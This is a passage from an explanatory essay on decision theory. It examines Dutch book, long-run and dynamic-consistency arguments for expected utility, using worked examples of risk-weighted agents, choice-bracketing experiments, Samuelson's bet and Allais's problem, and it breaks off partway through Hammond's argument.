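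Someone might still reject additivity because two losses together seem worse than the sum of the two taken separately. Armendt replies that this person should have objected earlier. If combined losses are disproportionately bad, so is the larger loss from doubling the stake on a single horse. But the argument had already assumed that the odds Mira accepts do not depend on the stakes, since the strength of her belief should not depend on how much she could lose. Armendt therefore thinks the critic is rejecting the whole idea of measuring belief by betting odds, not exposing a fallacy in one step.

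This reply covers only cases where the bets are worth *less* together than separately. Mira values her two tickets at 90 cents together and 80 cents separately, and Armendt admits that his point about stakes does not apply to cases like hers. He mentions people who overpay for one broad insurance policy compared with two narrow ones, but thinks such cases are uncommon enough that the Dutch book is still useful as an illustration.

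Lara Buchak's theory gives a systematic reason for values of this kind. Take an agent who wants only money and values each dollar as much as the last, but is cautious about risk. She prices a ticket that pays $1 with probability p at p² dollars. Suppose her credences are additive: 0.4 for Arrow, 0.4 for Bolt and 0.8 for "Arrow or Bolt". She will pay 16 cents for either horse's ticket but 64 cents for the two together, because holding both makes it much less likely that she ends up with nothing. Her prices don't add up, but they all double when the stakes double, so her odds don't depend on the stakes. One can therefore reject additivity without rejecting Armendt's assumption about stakes. Her case also shows that non-additive prices don't always reflect non-additive beliefs.

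One might answer Schick by appealing to utility theory, since expected utilities are additive in the required way. Armendt warns that the critic can then ask whether the axioms of utility theory assume what they are supposed to prove. He quotes Richard Jeffrey, who said of one of his own axioms, "The axiom is there because we need it". Appealing to utility theory is circular for anyone trying to derive expected utility from a betting argument.

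### Pricing a bet given the bets already held

Wolfgang Schwarz describes an agent who has placed a large bet that she will buy no more bets today. She should refuse almost any small bet, however good it looks on its own, because accepting it would lose her the large one. Even someone who maximises expected value must therefore take her existing bets into account. Mira's price for a Bolt ticket is 40 cents on its own but 50 cents once she has sold an Arrow ticket.

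If someone prices each new bet by the difference it makes to the price of the bets she already holds, her prices always add up to her price for the whole package. Assuming that these prices add up is harmless, but it doesn't produce a Dutch book against someone who has a single price for each package. The bookie needs the prices that the bettor would set for each bet alone.

Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, rejects the package principle and defends her theory with an example from the philosopher James Joyce, a critic of the theory. Jacob uses the squared-probability rule. One bookie will sell him a 10-cent ticket that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. Another will pay him 50 cents for an identical ticket. If Jacob accepted both offers, he would make 40 cents for certain.

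On its own, the ticket is worth only 0.3² = 9 cents to him, so he won't pay 10 cents for it. He also won't sell one for 50 cents if he doesn't already hold one, because he would then have a 70% chance of owing nothing and a 30% chance of owing $1, which by his rule is as bad as losing 1 − 0.7² = 51 cents. If he judges each offer alone, he turns down both and misses the sure 40-cent profit from accepting both.

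| Offer | Net value alone | Net value given the other trade |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket for 10¢ | −1¢ | +41¢ |
| Sell a ticket for 50¢ | −1¢ | +41¢ |

Once Jacob holds a ticket, selling one no longer exposes him to risk but removes it. He would sell for as little as 9 cents, so an offer of 50 cents is a bargain. Ranking all four packages gives 40 cents for both trades, nothing for neither, and a loss of 1 cent for either trade alone. Buchak concludes that he should make both trades. (Adam Elga uses a similar pair of bets to argue against imprecise credences.)

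Joyce objects that if Jacob visits the bookies in turn, he will refuse to buy the ticket and so won't have one when he reaches the buyer. Refusing a bet leaves his possessions unchanged, so it can't be a reason to lower his selling price. Buchak agrees, but denies that Jacob would refuse the ticket if he knew about the buyer. Only a *myopic* agent, who treats every choice as the only one he will ever face, would refuse it. Jacob ranks his four plans and buys the ticket as the first step of the best one. An agent who expects a long run of favourable bets has the same reason to look ahead.

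If he doesn't know about the buyer, he may miss the 40 cents. Buchak replies that this does not make him irrational, because he never knowingly turns the money down. This seems fair, since a person who maximises expected value can also miss a profit he can't foresee.

Buchak points out that expected utility maximisers must reject myopia too. Omar, who maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth, would accept the same coin bet twice on one toss if he judged each bet alone, and by his own utilities he would be worse off than if he had refused both. An argument against Jacob based on how he prices single bets also applies to Omar, so it can't show that expected utility is better than Buchak's rule.

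Christensen later limited his argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value it in proportion to its amount. Jacob fits this description but violates the package principle. The restriction closes the gap in step 4 only if a simple agent must also be indifferent to risk.

### Two choices on the same page

A defender of separate pricing might say that it is only a convenient simplification, and that sensible people will notice when their choices interact. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, tested this in an easy case. They gave 150 students two hypothetical decisions and asked them to look at both before answering either.

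| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | $240 for certain | 84% |
| Gains | 25% chance of $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Losses | Lose $750 for certain | 13% |
| Losses | 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

The most popular combination, with 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The least popular, with 3%, was the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The least popular combination is therefore $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined odds to another 86 students, all of them chose the better combination.

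The psychologists explained the pattern with *prospect theory*, their account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk among gains but seek it among losses. Neither tendency alone makes anyone choose a dominated package. The students chose one because they applied a different tendency to each half of the problem.

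The experiment by Rabin and Weizsäcker, in which 28% chose the dominated pair for real money, was a version of this one with pounds instead of dollars and the stakes divided by 100. They told participants about a £22 attendance fee a day in advance, partly so that losses would feel like losses of their own money. When the same small stakes were hypothetical, 34% chose the dominated pair, which was not a significant difference. When the hypothetical stakes were a hundred times larger, 54% did.

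They also surveyed a representative sample of Americans, using hypothetical dollars:

| Pair of decisions | Dominated choice when separate | When combinations were listed |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's original | 66% | 6% |
| A bet to win $600 or lose $500, and a choice between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 | 50% | 29% |
| $850 or an even chance of $100 or $1,600, and a choice between losing $650 and an even chance of losing $1,550 or winning $100 | 40% | 3% |

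The 29% in the middle row suggests that separate assessment doesn't explain every dominated choice. Those people saw the combinations laid out and still picked a worse one, and Rabin and Weizsäcker admit they have no good explanation.

They estimate from all the survey answers that 89% of people judge choices separately and 11% jointly. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same tastes, which is obviously false. A safer calculation compares two groups who faced identical combinations but saw different parts of them listed jointly. However much tastes vary, people who judged totals and preferred more money to less made at most 33% of the choices in those groups. Dominated choices were about as common among people with good mathematical skills as among others, so the difficulty doesn't seem to be arithmetic.

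### Whose risk attitudes make separate choices safe

The students' mixture of caution and risk-seeking is not needed for the mistake. Omar avoids risk everywhere, but the richer he is, the less he will give up to avoid a given gamble. Starting with $100, he faces these decisions and judges each on its own:

| Sure option | Coin bet | What the bet is worth to Omar | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Win $80 or lose $40 | $3.92 | The sure $4 |
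| $111 | Win $180 or win $60 | $111.66 | The bet |

Together, his choices give him an even chance of $184 or $64. The opposite choices would give him an even chance of $191 or $71. He gave up $16 in expected value to avoid one risk, then refused to give up $9 to avoid another with the same spread.

Rabin and Weizsäcker use this method to prove that, under expected utility, judging independent gambles separately is safe only for someone who has constant absolute risk aversion or is indifferent to risk. For anyone else, there is some pair of decisions where judging separately loses her almost the full difference between the amounts she would pay to avoid the same risk at two payoff levels.

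Rabin and Weizsäcker add that a person can make the mistake even if she gives nearly all the weight to her total winnings and only a little to each choice separately. For the average tastes they estimated from the survey, one pair of decisions could cost about $183, with payoffs ranging from a loss of $1,550 to a gain of $2,500.

Omar obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms within each decision and still ends up with a dominated package, so obeying them in this way doesn't guarantee sensible choices. Rabin and Weizsäcker credit this general point to Peter Wakker. The axioms rule out a dominated package only if Omar applies them to the whole package, and they don't specify which choices to group together.

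### Testing for separate assessment directly

Anyone who picks the dominated pair in Tversky and Kahneman's problem can't be judging the two decisions by their combined outcomes. But the other answers tell us little about how people chose, because a person could reach any of them by judging the decisions separately. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) designed experiments that could also show that someone is *not* judging decisions separately.

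In these experiments, each decision had several parts, and only the total payoff counted. For example, suppose a very cautious person has two accounts of $10 each to spend on tickets for a single coin toss. Each ticket pays $1 if it wins. One account can buy heads tickets for 50 cents and tails tickets for $1, and the other has the prices reversed. If she considers each account alone, she will buy equal numbers of heads and tails tickets and receive $6.67 from each account whichever way the coin lands. If she considered both together, she would buy only the cheap tickets with each account and be certain of $20 instead of $13.33.

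The researchers repeated some parts, pairing them with different other parts each time. If a person judges each part separately, her choices in every part must fit one set of preferences, while if she judges the parts jointly, her totals must fit one set. These tests require no assumption about how cautious she is. Participants divided money between assets in one experiment and between people in another. In a third, they shopped for imaginary goods under a payoff formula set by the researchers, so everyone had the same known goal.

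Across the three experiments, 40–43% of participants passed the test for separate assessment and 0–16% passed the test for joint assessment. In a 2020 draft, Ellis and Freeman reported that 45–57% passed neither. They also assigned each participant to the model that best fit their choices, adjusting for the fact that some models are easier to fit than others. In the published version, *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, separate assessment was the best fit for 74% of participants, joint assessment for 13% and something in between for 6%.

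The small number of intermediate cases suggests that assessing bets separately is a shortcut that people either use or don't, rather than a slight neglect of the combined outcome. People who use it may not know how to combine the bets, may not realise that doing so would help, or may want to save effort. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

People may sometimes have good reason to treat risks separately. Rabin and Weizsäcker mention a theory on which people care about good and bad *news* about their wealth, so gambles settled on different days affect them separately. That theory would not justify the choices in their own experiment, where all the gambles were settled at once.

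Dominated choices are useful evidence because they are mistakes for anybody who prefers more money to less. They show that separate assessment can be costly without assuming any particular rule for judging totals, but for the same reason they can't show which rule is correct. When Rabin and Weizsäcker listed all four combinations in the laboratory, nobody chose the dominated one, but the participants still disagreed about the rest:

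| Combination | Share choosing it | Expected value | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky gain, risky loss | 51% | −£5.00 | −£10.00 |
| Risky gain, sure loss | 38% | −£5.00 | −£7.50 |
| Sure gain, sure loss | 11% | −£5.10 | −£5.10 |

The top two combinations have the same expected value, and the bottom one is best by maximin. An expected utility maximiser could choose any of the three, depending on her utilities.

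## Judging an argument from the long run

Arguments from the long run go in the opposite direction to betting arguments, which start from single bets and draw a conclusion about the package. Over a lifetime a person faces a great many gambles, and by the law of large numbers her average winnings per gamble will almost certainly be close to the average of their expected values. So, the argument goes, she should choose whatever has the highest expected value each time. In Titelbaum's textbook version, shares return $46 on average. An investor who knew she would face the same purchase many times should expect about $46 per share, so it is sensible for her to pay any price up to that.

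The usual test case comes from the economist Paul Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He offered his lunch companions a bet on a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused because he would "feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets. He thought the law of averages would make him almost sure to come out ahead over a hundred tosses.

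He was right about the odds. One bet has a mean of $50 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of $150. For independent bets, the means add up, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of bets. A hundred bets therefore have a mean of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,500. The colleague would lose money only if he won 33 tosses or fewer, and the chance of that is about 0.04%.

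### What the law of large numbers leaves out

| Number of bets | Mean total | Standard deviation of the total | Standard deviation of the average per bet | Chance of a loss | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $150 | $150 | 50% | −$100 |
| 10 | $500 | $474 | $47 | 17% | −$1,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $15 | 0.04% | −$10,000 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $15,000 | $1.50 | Practically nil | −$1,000,000 |

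The law of large numbers is about the average result per bet, which settles down as bets are added. The total spreads out, and the worst possible total gets worse. Samuelson points out that a company that insures twice as many ships doubles the range of its possible losses, and that its owners are safer when more of them share the risk. He thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1, which have a mean of $50, a standard deviation of $15 and a worst result of −$100.

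It is also not enough that the series will very probably make money. Few people would accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, though they would more likely than not come out ahead. Samuelson shows that always choosing the option more likely to leave one better off can lead to circular preferences. Let X be a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, and let Z be a separate gamble with a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. Someone following this rule would prefer X to doing nothing, and doing nothing to Z. But they would also prefer Z to X, because Z does better unless X wins $1 and Z loses $1, and the chance of that is only 26%.

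People differ in how much the remaining 0.04% matters to them. For the woman with constant absolute risk aversion, whose utility is −e^(−x/100), one of Samuelson's bets is as bad as a sure loss of $35.54, and a hundred independent ones are as bad as a sure loss of $3,554. Very large total losses are extremely improbable, but she minds them so much that they outweigh all the other outcomes. She maximises expected utility and makes no mistake about the probabilities, so the law of large numbers alone can't show that she should take the series.

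### From the parts to the whole, and back

Jacob, who values money in proportion to its amount but weights chances by squaring them, gives the same answers as Samuelson's colleague. If a gamble has a probability p of paying at least some amount, two independent draws from it have a probability p² of both paying at least that amount. So Jacob values a gamble at the expected value of the lower of two draws. In one of Samuelson's bets, both draws win a quarter of the time, so he values the bet at ¼ × $200 − ¾ × $100 = −$25.

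The value of n bets is 50n − 150n × C(2n, n)/4ⁿ dollars, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n.

| Bets | Value to Jacob | Amount added by the last bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25.00 | −$25.00 |
| 2 | −$12.50 | +$12.50 |
| 3 | $9.38 | +$21.88 |
| 10 | $236 | +$36.09 |
| 100 | $4,155 | +$45.75 |

Jacob refuses any one of these bets on its own but accepts a package of three or more. The expected value of n bets grows in proportion to n, while his deduction for risk grows roughly with the square root of n, so the deduction per bet shrinks towards zero.

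Arguments from the long run can therefore go wrong either by inferring that the whole is acceptable because each part is (agglomeration), or by inferring that each part should be taken because the whole is good (the *converse*).

| Premise | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Each bet is acceptable alone | The package is acceptable | No. Omar can take one bet and refuse two |
| Each bet is unacceptable alone | The package is unacceptable | No. Jacob refuses one bet and takes three |
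| Taking the whole package is best | Each bet is acceptable alone | No. Jacob again |
| Taking the whole package is best | Each bet is worth keeping, given the others | Yes |

If Omar, who maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth, had $220 instead of his usual $100, he would accept one of Samuelson's bets but refuse two. One bet raises his expected log wealth from 5.394 to 5.414, while two lower it to 5.241, because losing both would leave him with $20. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds this pattern among people who mind a given risk less as they get richer. He proves that when the gambles are small, such a person must be richer to accept a package containing more of them. He calculates examples for larger gambles. Someone whose utility is −1 divided by wealth will take one of Samuelson's bets if she has at least $401,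 but needs $1,103 to take eleven.

The last inference in the table is safe because dropping one bet can't improve a package that is already best. But the inference supports a bet only for someone who holds the others.

The argument from the long run uses the converse of the agglomeration principle. Its premise is that taking every favourable bet makes a good package, and its conclusion is that each bet is worth taking. The conclusion follows if the person will actually take the rest of the series. If the series is only imaginary, as when someone defends a one-off decision by asking what would happen if she made it a thousand times, the argument relies on the third inference, which fails.

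### Samuelson's theorem

Samuelson thought that his colleague, who professed to maximise expected utility, had contradicted himself. Suppose an expected utility maximiser would refuse one bet at every level of wealth she might have during the series, from $9,900 below her present wealth to $19,800 above it. Samuelson proved that she must then refuse the hundred bets. Working backwards from the last bet:

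1. Once 99 bets are over, she has some definite wealth within the range. Adding another bet would lower her expected utility, whatever that wealth is.
2. Her expected utility for the whole series is the average over all the ways the first 99 bets can turn out. So a hundred bets are worse than 99.
3. By the same reasoning, 99 bets are worse than 98, and so on down to one bet, which is worse than none.
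4. By transitivity, a hundred bets are worse than none.

This argument agglomerates refusals. The first two lines show that an extra bet makes things worse *whatever other bets she holds*, and the conclusion then follows from Huemer's principle that two wrongs don't make a right. Equivalently, anyone who would take the hundred bets must be willing to take a single bet at *some* wealth within the range, though not necessarily at her present wealth.

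So the colleague may still be maximising expected utility. Suppose each dollar that takes him below his present wealth counts 3.5 times as much as a dollar above it. One bet then has an expected utility of ½ × 200 − ½ × 350 = −75, two have −25 and three have +56.25. The negative value for two bets also fits his remark to Samuelson that he would refuse two tosses. If he were $200 richer and still counted losses from the old level, he would take a bet, because losing couldn't take him below that level. The theorem's premise is therefore false of him. Samuelson warns in a footnote that someone may refuse one bet and accept a long series if single bets become acceptable at higher incomes.

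Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, suggests a test of whether the premise is true of most people who would refuse the bet: would their answer change if they had paid $10,000 less or $20,000 more off their mortgage? For many people it wouldn't. But if an expected utility maximiser would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, the consequences are bizarre. Her refusal means that the next $200 is worth less to her than the last $100. Assuming that extra money never becomes more valuable as she gets richer, the second $100 she would win must be worth less than half the $100 she would lose. The same holds at every level of wealth, so the value of $100 at least halves with each $200 gained, and after $2,000 it has fallen to less than a thousandth of what it was. All the gains together are then worth less than twice the first $100 lost, so she would refuse an even chance of losing $200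 or winning $20,000. The economist Matthew Rabin published this result in 2000.

Economists have drawn opposite lessons from this. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler concluded that refusing the single bet is a mistake. Lola Lopes and Rabin thought the colleague's answers were sensible enough to count against expected utility.

Jacob meets the premise, because he values every dollar equally and would refuse the single bet at any wealth. But he accepts the series, so his rule must break a step in the proof. Stefánsson traces the disagreement to *event-wise dominance*, the principle that if someone would prefer X to Y whichever of several events she learned had happened, she should prefer X now. Suppose Jacob already has one bet and can add a second. Whether he learned that the first had won or lost, he would not want the second, which would be worth −$25 to him. Yet before the first toss he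 prefers two bets to one, because he values two at −$12.50 and one at −$25.

Stefánsson argues that Jacob can give a reason for this, odd as it looks. In every state where the second coin wins, he does better with two bets. Ordinary dominance, which compares results in each fully specified state, therefore doesn't count against him. Event-wise dominance is much stronger. Together with a completeness assumption, it implies the sure-thing principle, the main axiom in Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory and the one that theories like Buchak's reject. So Samuelson's theorem shows what follows within expected utility theory, but using it against Jacob would assume most of what is in dispute.

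### Thoma's dilemma

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, argues that even if Jacob's rule makes sense of the colleague's answers, that success is hollow, because nobody faces only one gamble. Consider a commuter who can cycle to work and always arrive on time, or take a train that may get her there early or late. If the stakes, in utility, are the same as in Samuelson's bet and she follows the squared rule, she will cycle on both mornings when she considers two together, but take the train every time when she considers three. Thinking about lunch can also change her mind, if one of the restaurants is a similar gamble.

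Thoma presents defenders of the rule with a dilemma. On one side, the commuter makes a single plan for all her risky choices and sticks to it. Her lifetime then contains so many small gambles that the deduction for each becomes tiny, and she chooses almost as if she were maximising ordinary expected utility. The aversion to small risks that the theory was meant to vindicate disappears. On the other side, she may group her choices as she likes, or abandon her plans. The same attitude to risk could then lead her to take every train or none, so the theory neither guides her nor describes a steady trait of character. (Thoma puts the value of the hundred bets at $4,004.56, but the formula gives $4,155.)

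The first half of the dilemma uses the safe version of the converse, that each small gamble is worth taking given the rest of her plan. This requires that she will actually take the other gambles and that their outcomes are still uncertain. With 99 bets undecided, a further bet is worth $45.75 to Jacob. Once those 99 coins have landed, it is worth −$25, however much he has won or lost, so only undecided bets can give him a reason to take another. Stefánsson (2020) argues in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse* that if the colleague learns each result before the next offer, he will rationally refuse all hundred bets, because he can't make his later choices in advance.

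Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, applies similar reasoning to moral choices. In his example, an official chooses between two treatments for 1,000 patients. One has an even chance of saving everyone or no one, and the other is certain to save 400. Across 100 such outbreaks, always choosing the risky treatment has only a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than always choosing the safe one. Zhao admits that this doesn't settle what to do in a single outbreak. A risk-averse person may care about the 2.8%, and even infinitely many repetitions would not make the better result strictly certain. Zhao therefore adds the premise that each choice should fit the series of choices the agent would prefer, and he exempts people who are extraordinarily averse to risk.

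That premise is the converse of agglomeration, stated openly. It is plausible for an official who sets a policy for a hundred outbreaks. It is less plausible when strangers make the other choices in the series, or when the official has no reason to expect those choices to follow the same policy. In Stefánsson's *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, the series is the other risks a society will face, and a planner who takes these into account should favour some policies that would seem too risky in isolation.

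### How many bets make a long run?

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson answers Thoma and Zhao by listing cases where risk aversion still makes a difference. If a risky option and a safe one have equal expected values, Jacob prefers the safe one however many times the choice is repeated. For example, he values a hundred of Samuelson's bets at $4,155, so he would rather have their expected value of $5,000 for sure. A big enough gamble also outweighs any given number of small ones. If Jacob already had a hundred of Samuelson's bets, adding an even chance of winning $200,000 or losing $100,000 would lower the package's value to him from $4,155 to about −$20,400. And if he can't commit himself in advance, he will become cautious again near the end of his life, when few gambles remain.

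Wilkinson also points out that a limit theorem says nothing about any particular number of repetitions. For Jacob there is a rough formula. Call the difference in expected value between a gamble and a sure alternative its *edge*. He will prefer a series of gambles to the same number of sure alternatives once their number exceeds about

(standard deviation ÷ edge)² ÷ π.

| Gamble | Edge | Standard deviation | Repetitions Jacob needs |
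|---|---|---|---|
| Win $200 or lose $100 on a coin toss | $50 | $150 | 3 |
| Win $101 or lose $100 on a coin toss | 50¢ | $100.50 | About 12,900 |
| A 1% chance of curing 101 people of blindness, instead of curing one for certain | 0.01 cures | 10 cures | About 320,000 |
| A one-in-a-million chance of $100 million, for $50 | $50 | $100,000 | About 1.1 million |

Wilkinson says that in his blindness case the squared rule favours the gamble after only 11 repetitions. This is a miscalculation, and the correct number strengthens his argument. He finds that an expected utility maximiser needs more than 2,500 repetitions to favour the gamble if their utility is the square root of the number cured, and more than 5,000 if it is logarithmic.

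Wilkinson tries to prove that most expected utility maximisers do come round eventually. His theorem covers anyone whose aversion to a given risk steadily rises or steadily falls as she gets richer. As stated, it is false. Suppose a gain of v hundred dollars has a utility of v − e^(−v), which makes her less averse to risk as she gets richer. Refusing Samuelson's bet then has a utility of −1. Taking it once has an expected utility of −0.93, so she accepts. Taking it twice has −1.04, three times has −1.41 and ten times about −30, and it only gets worse from there. The proof relies on the chance of a terrible total becoming very small, but the harm from that total can grow faster than its chance shrinks. (His matching theorem for risk-weighted rules does hold when utility is proportional to value.)

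Wilkinson's last reply to Thoma is less convincing. He suggests that people who seem mildly averse to risk in single choices may have stronger attitudes to risk than we thought, strong enough to affect their choices even over the long run. For Samuelson's bet, the aversion would have to be implausibly strong. Even someone who values a gamble at the expected value of the lowest of a thousand draws would find the hundred bets slightly better than nothing. So Wilkinson shows that Buchak's theory is a real alternative to expected utility, especially for large decisions, but he doesn't justify the colleague's refusal of a small, very favourable bet that the colleague expects to see many times again.

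When a choice really is unique, an argument for taking the risk can't rely on repetition. The essay *On expected utility, part 2* offers one such argument. A thousand people are drowning, and a rescuer can either save one of them, chosen at random, or take a 1% chance of saving them all. The gamble raises each person's chance of survival from 0.1% to 1%, so every one of them would want her to take it.

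### Armstrong's replacement for independence

The long run can also replace the independence axiom. Armstrong's *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009) keeps the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and adds two conditions. One is that the agent is not risk-loving, so she never prefers a gamble with a positive mean to a sure payment of that mean. The other covers gambles with little spread relative to their mean. For a discount of 1%, say, there must be some ratio of standard deviation to mean below which she prefers the gamble to a sure payment of 99% of its mean, and there must be such a ratio for every other discount, however small.

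Suppose she will choose whether to accept each of n independent gambles, all with the same positive mean and with standard deviations below some fixed limit. The ratio of standard deviation to mean for the whole package shrinks as n grows. For Samuelson's bet, it is 3/√n, or 0.3 for a hundred bets and 0.03 for ten thousand. For large enough n, she therefore prefers the package to receiving 99% of its mean for certain. If she turned down more than 1% of the gambles, the rest would have a combined mean of less than 99% of the package's mean, and she can't value them at more than their mean. So she must accept at least 99% of the gambles. The same argument works for any other percentage short of 100.

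Armstrong's argument moves from a whole series of gambles to *nearly all* of the gambles in it, so it doesn't imply that an agent must accept any particular one, and it doesn't apply to a gamble offered alone. Jacob satisfies both conditions, since his deduction for risk is never more than about 0.58 standard deviations, and he still refuses a single bet. Without independence, expected utility maximisation follows only for someone who judges a long series as a whole.

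The condition about spread is also more open to dispute than it looks. If the numbers are dollars, the woman with constant absolute risk aversion obeys independence but violates this condition, because she dislikes a million of Samuelson's bets as much per bet as she dislikes one. Armstrong avoids this problem by taking a utility function as given and measuring the gambles in utility. But the proof then adds up utilities across gambles, so it faces the same objection as Pruss's.

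### Linked bets, ruin and rare fortunes

Even someone who accepts the inference from the whole series to each bet must check that the law of large numbers applies to the series. If one toss decides all hundred of Samuelson's bets, the mean is still $5,000, but the standard deviation is $15,000, the chance of a loss is 50% and the package is worth −$2,500 to Jacob. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of bets keeps the standard deviation of the average result above about $47, however many bets there are. Investments that all depend on the same economy are correlated in this way.

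A gambler may also run out of money before she has made enough bets for the long-run average to mean much to her. If she keeps taking Samuelson's bet, and must stop when she can't cover a $100 loss, her chance of eventually going broke is 62% if she starts with $100, 9% if she starts with $500 and 0.8% if she starts with $1,000.

The problem is worse if the stakes grow with her wealth. Suppose she gets Samuelson's two-to-one odds but bets 60% of everything she has on each toss. A win multiplies her wealth by 2.2 and a loss by 0.4, so her *expected* wealth rises by 30% per toss. But one win and one loss leave her with 2.2 × 0.4 = 88% of what she had. After a hundred tosses she has a 76% chance of being behind, and with 50 wins she would have less than 0.2% of her starting wealth. Collins, in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, describes a similar bet that costs an individual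 about 5% of his wealth per flip over time. When results multiply, the average *logarithm* of the growth factor converges over many tosses. An argument from the long run then favours Omar's way of choosing over expected value, at least for someone who cares about where she will almost certainly end up.

When a bet's payoff is enormous but very rare, a person can't take the bet enough times to reach the long run. A $50 ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of paying $100 million has the same expected profit as Samuelson's bet, but a person who buys a hundred of these tickets has a 99.99% chance of losing the whole $5,000. The St. Petersburg game, whose expected value is infinite, is a more extreme case. Samuelson observes that however much his colleague paid per game, he would be virtually sure to come out ahead if he played often enough, but at $100 a game, that would take something like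 10³⁰ games.

Some gambles have no stable long-run average. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, has no expected value, and the average of a million independent draws from it is exactly as spread out as a single draw. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that our evidence about the value of humanity's future supports a distribution of this kind. If he is right, repetition would not bring the average any closer to a fixed number, and there would be no expected value to maximise.

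## Judging an argument from dynamic consistency

Arguments from betting and from the long run combine many gambles. An argument from *dynamic consistency* needs only one gamble, provided that its uncertainty is resolved in stages and the agent has a choice to make between them. Someone who violates the independence axiom can plan one choice and then prefer another when the time comes, even though her tastes have not changed and nothing unforeseen has happened. Many decision theorists conclude that such preferences are irrational. If they are right, rationality requires independence, which together with the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms implies that a rational agent maximises expected utility.

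### Allais's problem as a tree

Allais's problem consists of two choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D. The payoffs depend on which of 100 tickets is drawn.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

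Many people prefer A to B, because A's payoff is certain, and D to C, because D's prize is five times as large and the chances of winning are nearly the same. But A pays the same as B on tickets 12–100, and C pays the same as D. On the first eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

Vera has these Allais preferences, and she would also rather have $1 million for certain than a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She faces a *decision tree*, a set of choices and chance events in a fixed order. The draw comes first. If the ticket is one of 12–100, she gets nothing. If it is one of 1–11, an 11% chance, she learns only that it is one of those eleven, and she must choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million unless the ticket is number 1.

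A *plan* specifies a choice at every point she might reach. Planning to take the million amounts to C, and planning to gamble amounts to D, so before the draw she prefers the plan to gamble. But if she reaches the choice, she has already avoided the 89% chance of getting nothing, and she now prefers the certain million.

Now suppose that before the draw, an organiser offers to lock in the gamble for a $100 fee, which Vera must pay whichever ticket is drawn. She likes D so much more than C that she would rather pay the fee for D than have C for free.

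| Course of action | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the offer, then take the million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Refuse the offer, then gamble | $0 | $5,000,000 | $0 |
| Pay to lock in the gamble | −$100 | $4,999,900 | −$100 |

Paying is dominated, because refusing and then gambling is $100 better on every ticket. Vera could make her choices in the decision tree in three ways.

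She can choose without foresight, picking the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. She then refuses the offer, intending to gamble, but takes the million if she reaches the choice. She pays nothing but ends up with C, the course she liked least. A different pair of offers would cost her money. If she started out committed to taking the million, she would pay $100 before the draw to switch to the gamble, and another $100 to switch back if she reached the choice.

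She can instead work backwards from the last choice. She predicts that she would take the million, so refusing the offer would leave her with C. She prefers D with the fee to C, so she pays.

Or she can get D for free by holding to a plan. She refuses the offer, and if she reaches the choice, she gambles because that was the plan.

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post by Ihor on the forum LessWrong, at first claimed that foresight protects people like Vera from money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in the comments that, by the usual definition, a money pump is any case where an agent knowingly pays for something she could have kept for free. Vera's single payment fits that definition, and Ihor added a correction.

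Her trouble depends on her third preference, for a certain million over the 10/11 chance. Gustafsson (2020) notes in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* that Allais preferences do not imply this third preference. Theo, for example, squares chances as Jacob does, but $5 million is worth only twice as much to him as $1 million. If $1 million is worth 1, he values A at 1, B at 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, C at 0.11² = 0.0121 and D at 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. He therefore has Allais preferences, since he prefers A to B and D to C. But he values a 10/11 chance of $5 million at 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.65, which is more than the certain million, so if he reaches the choice he will gamble, as planned. Squaring keeps equal ratios equal, so his rule gives the same ranking before and after the draw in this tree, and an argument against him needs a different one.

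### Hammond's argument

The best-known argument from dynamic consistency is in Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). It has three main premises. (A plan's *prospect* is the overall gamble that the agent gets by following it.)

1. Any finite tree of choices and chance events is a possible situation.
2. At each choice, the agent considers only what can still happen, and chooses as she would if the rest of the tree were a fresh problem.
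3. She follows a plan if and only if she would choose its prospect in one direct choice among the prospects of all the available plans.

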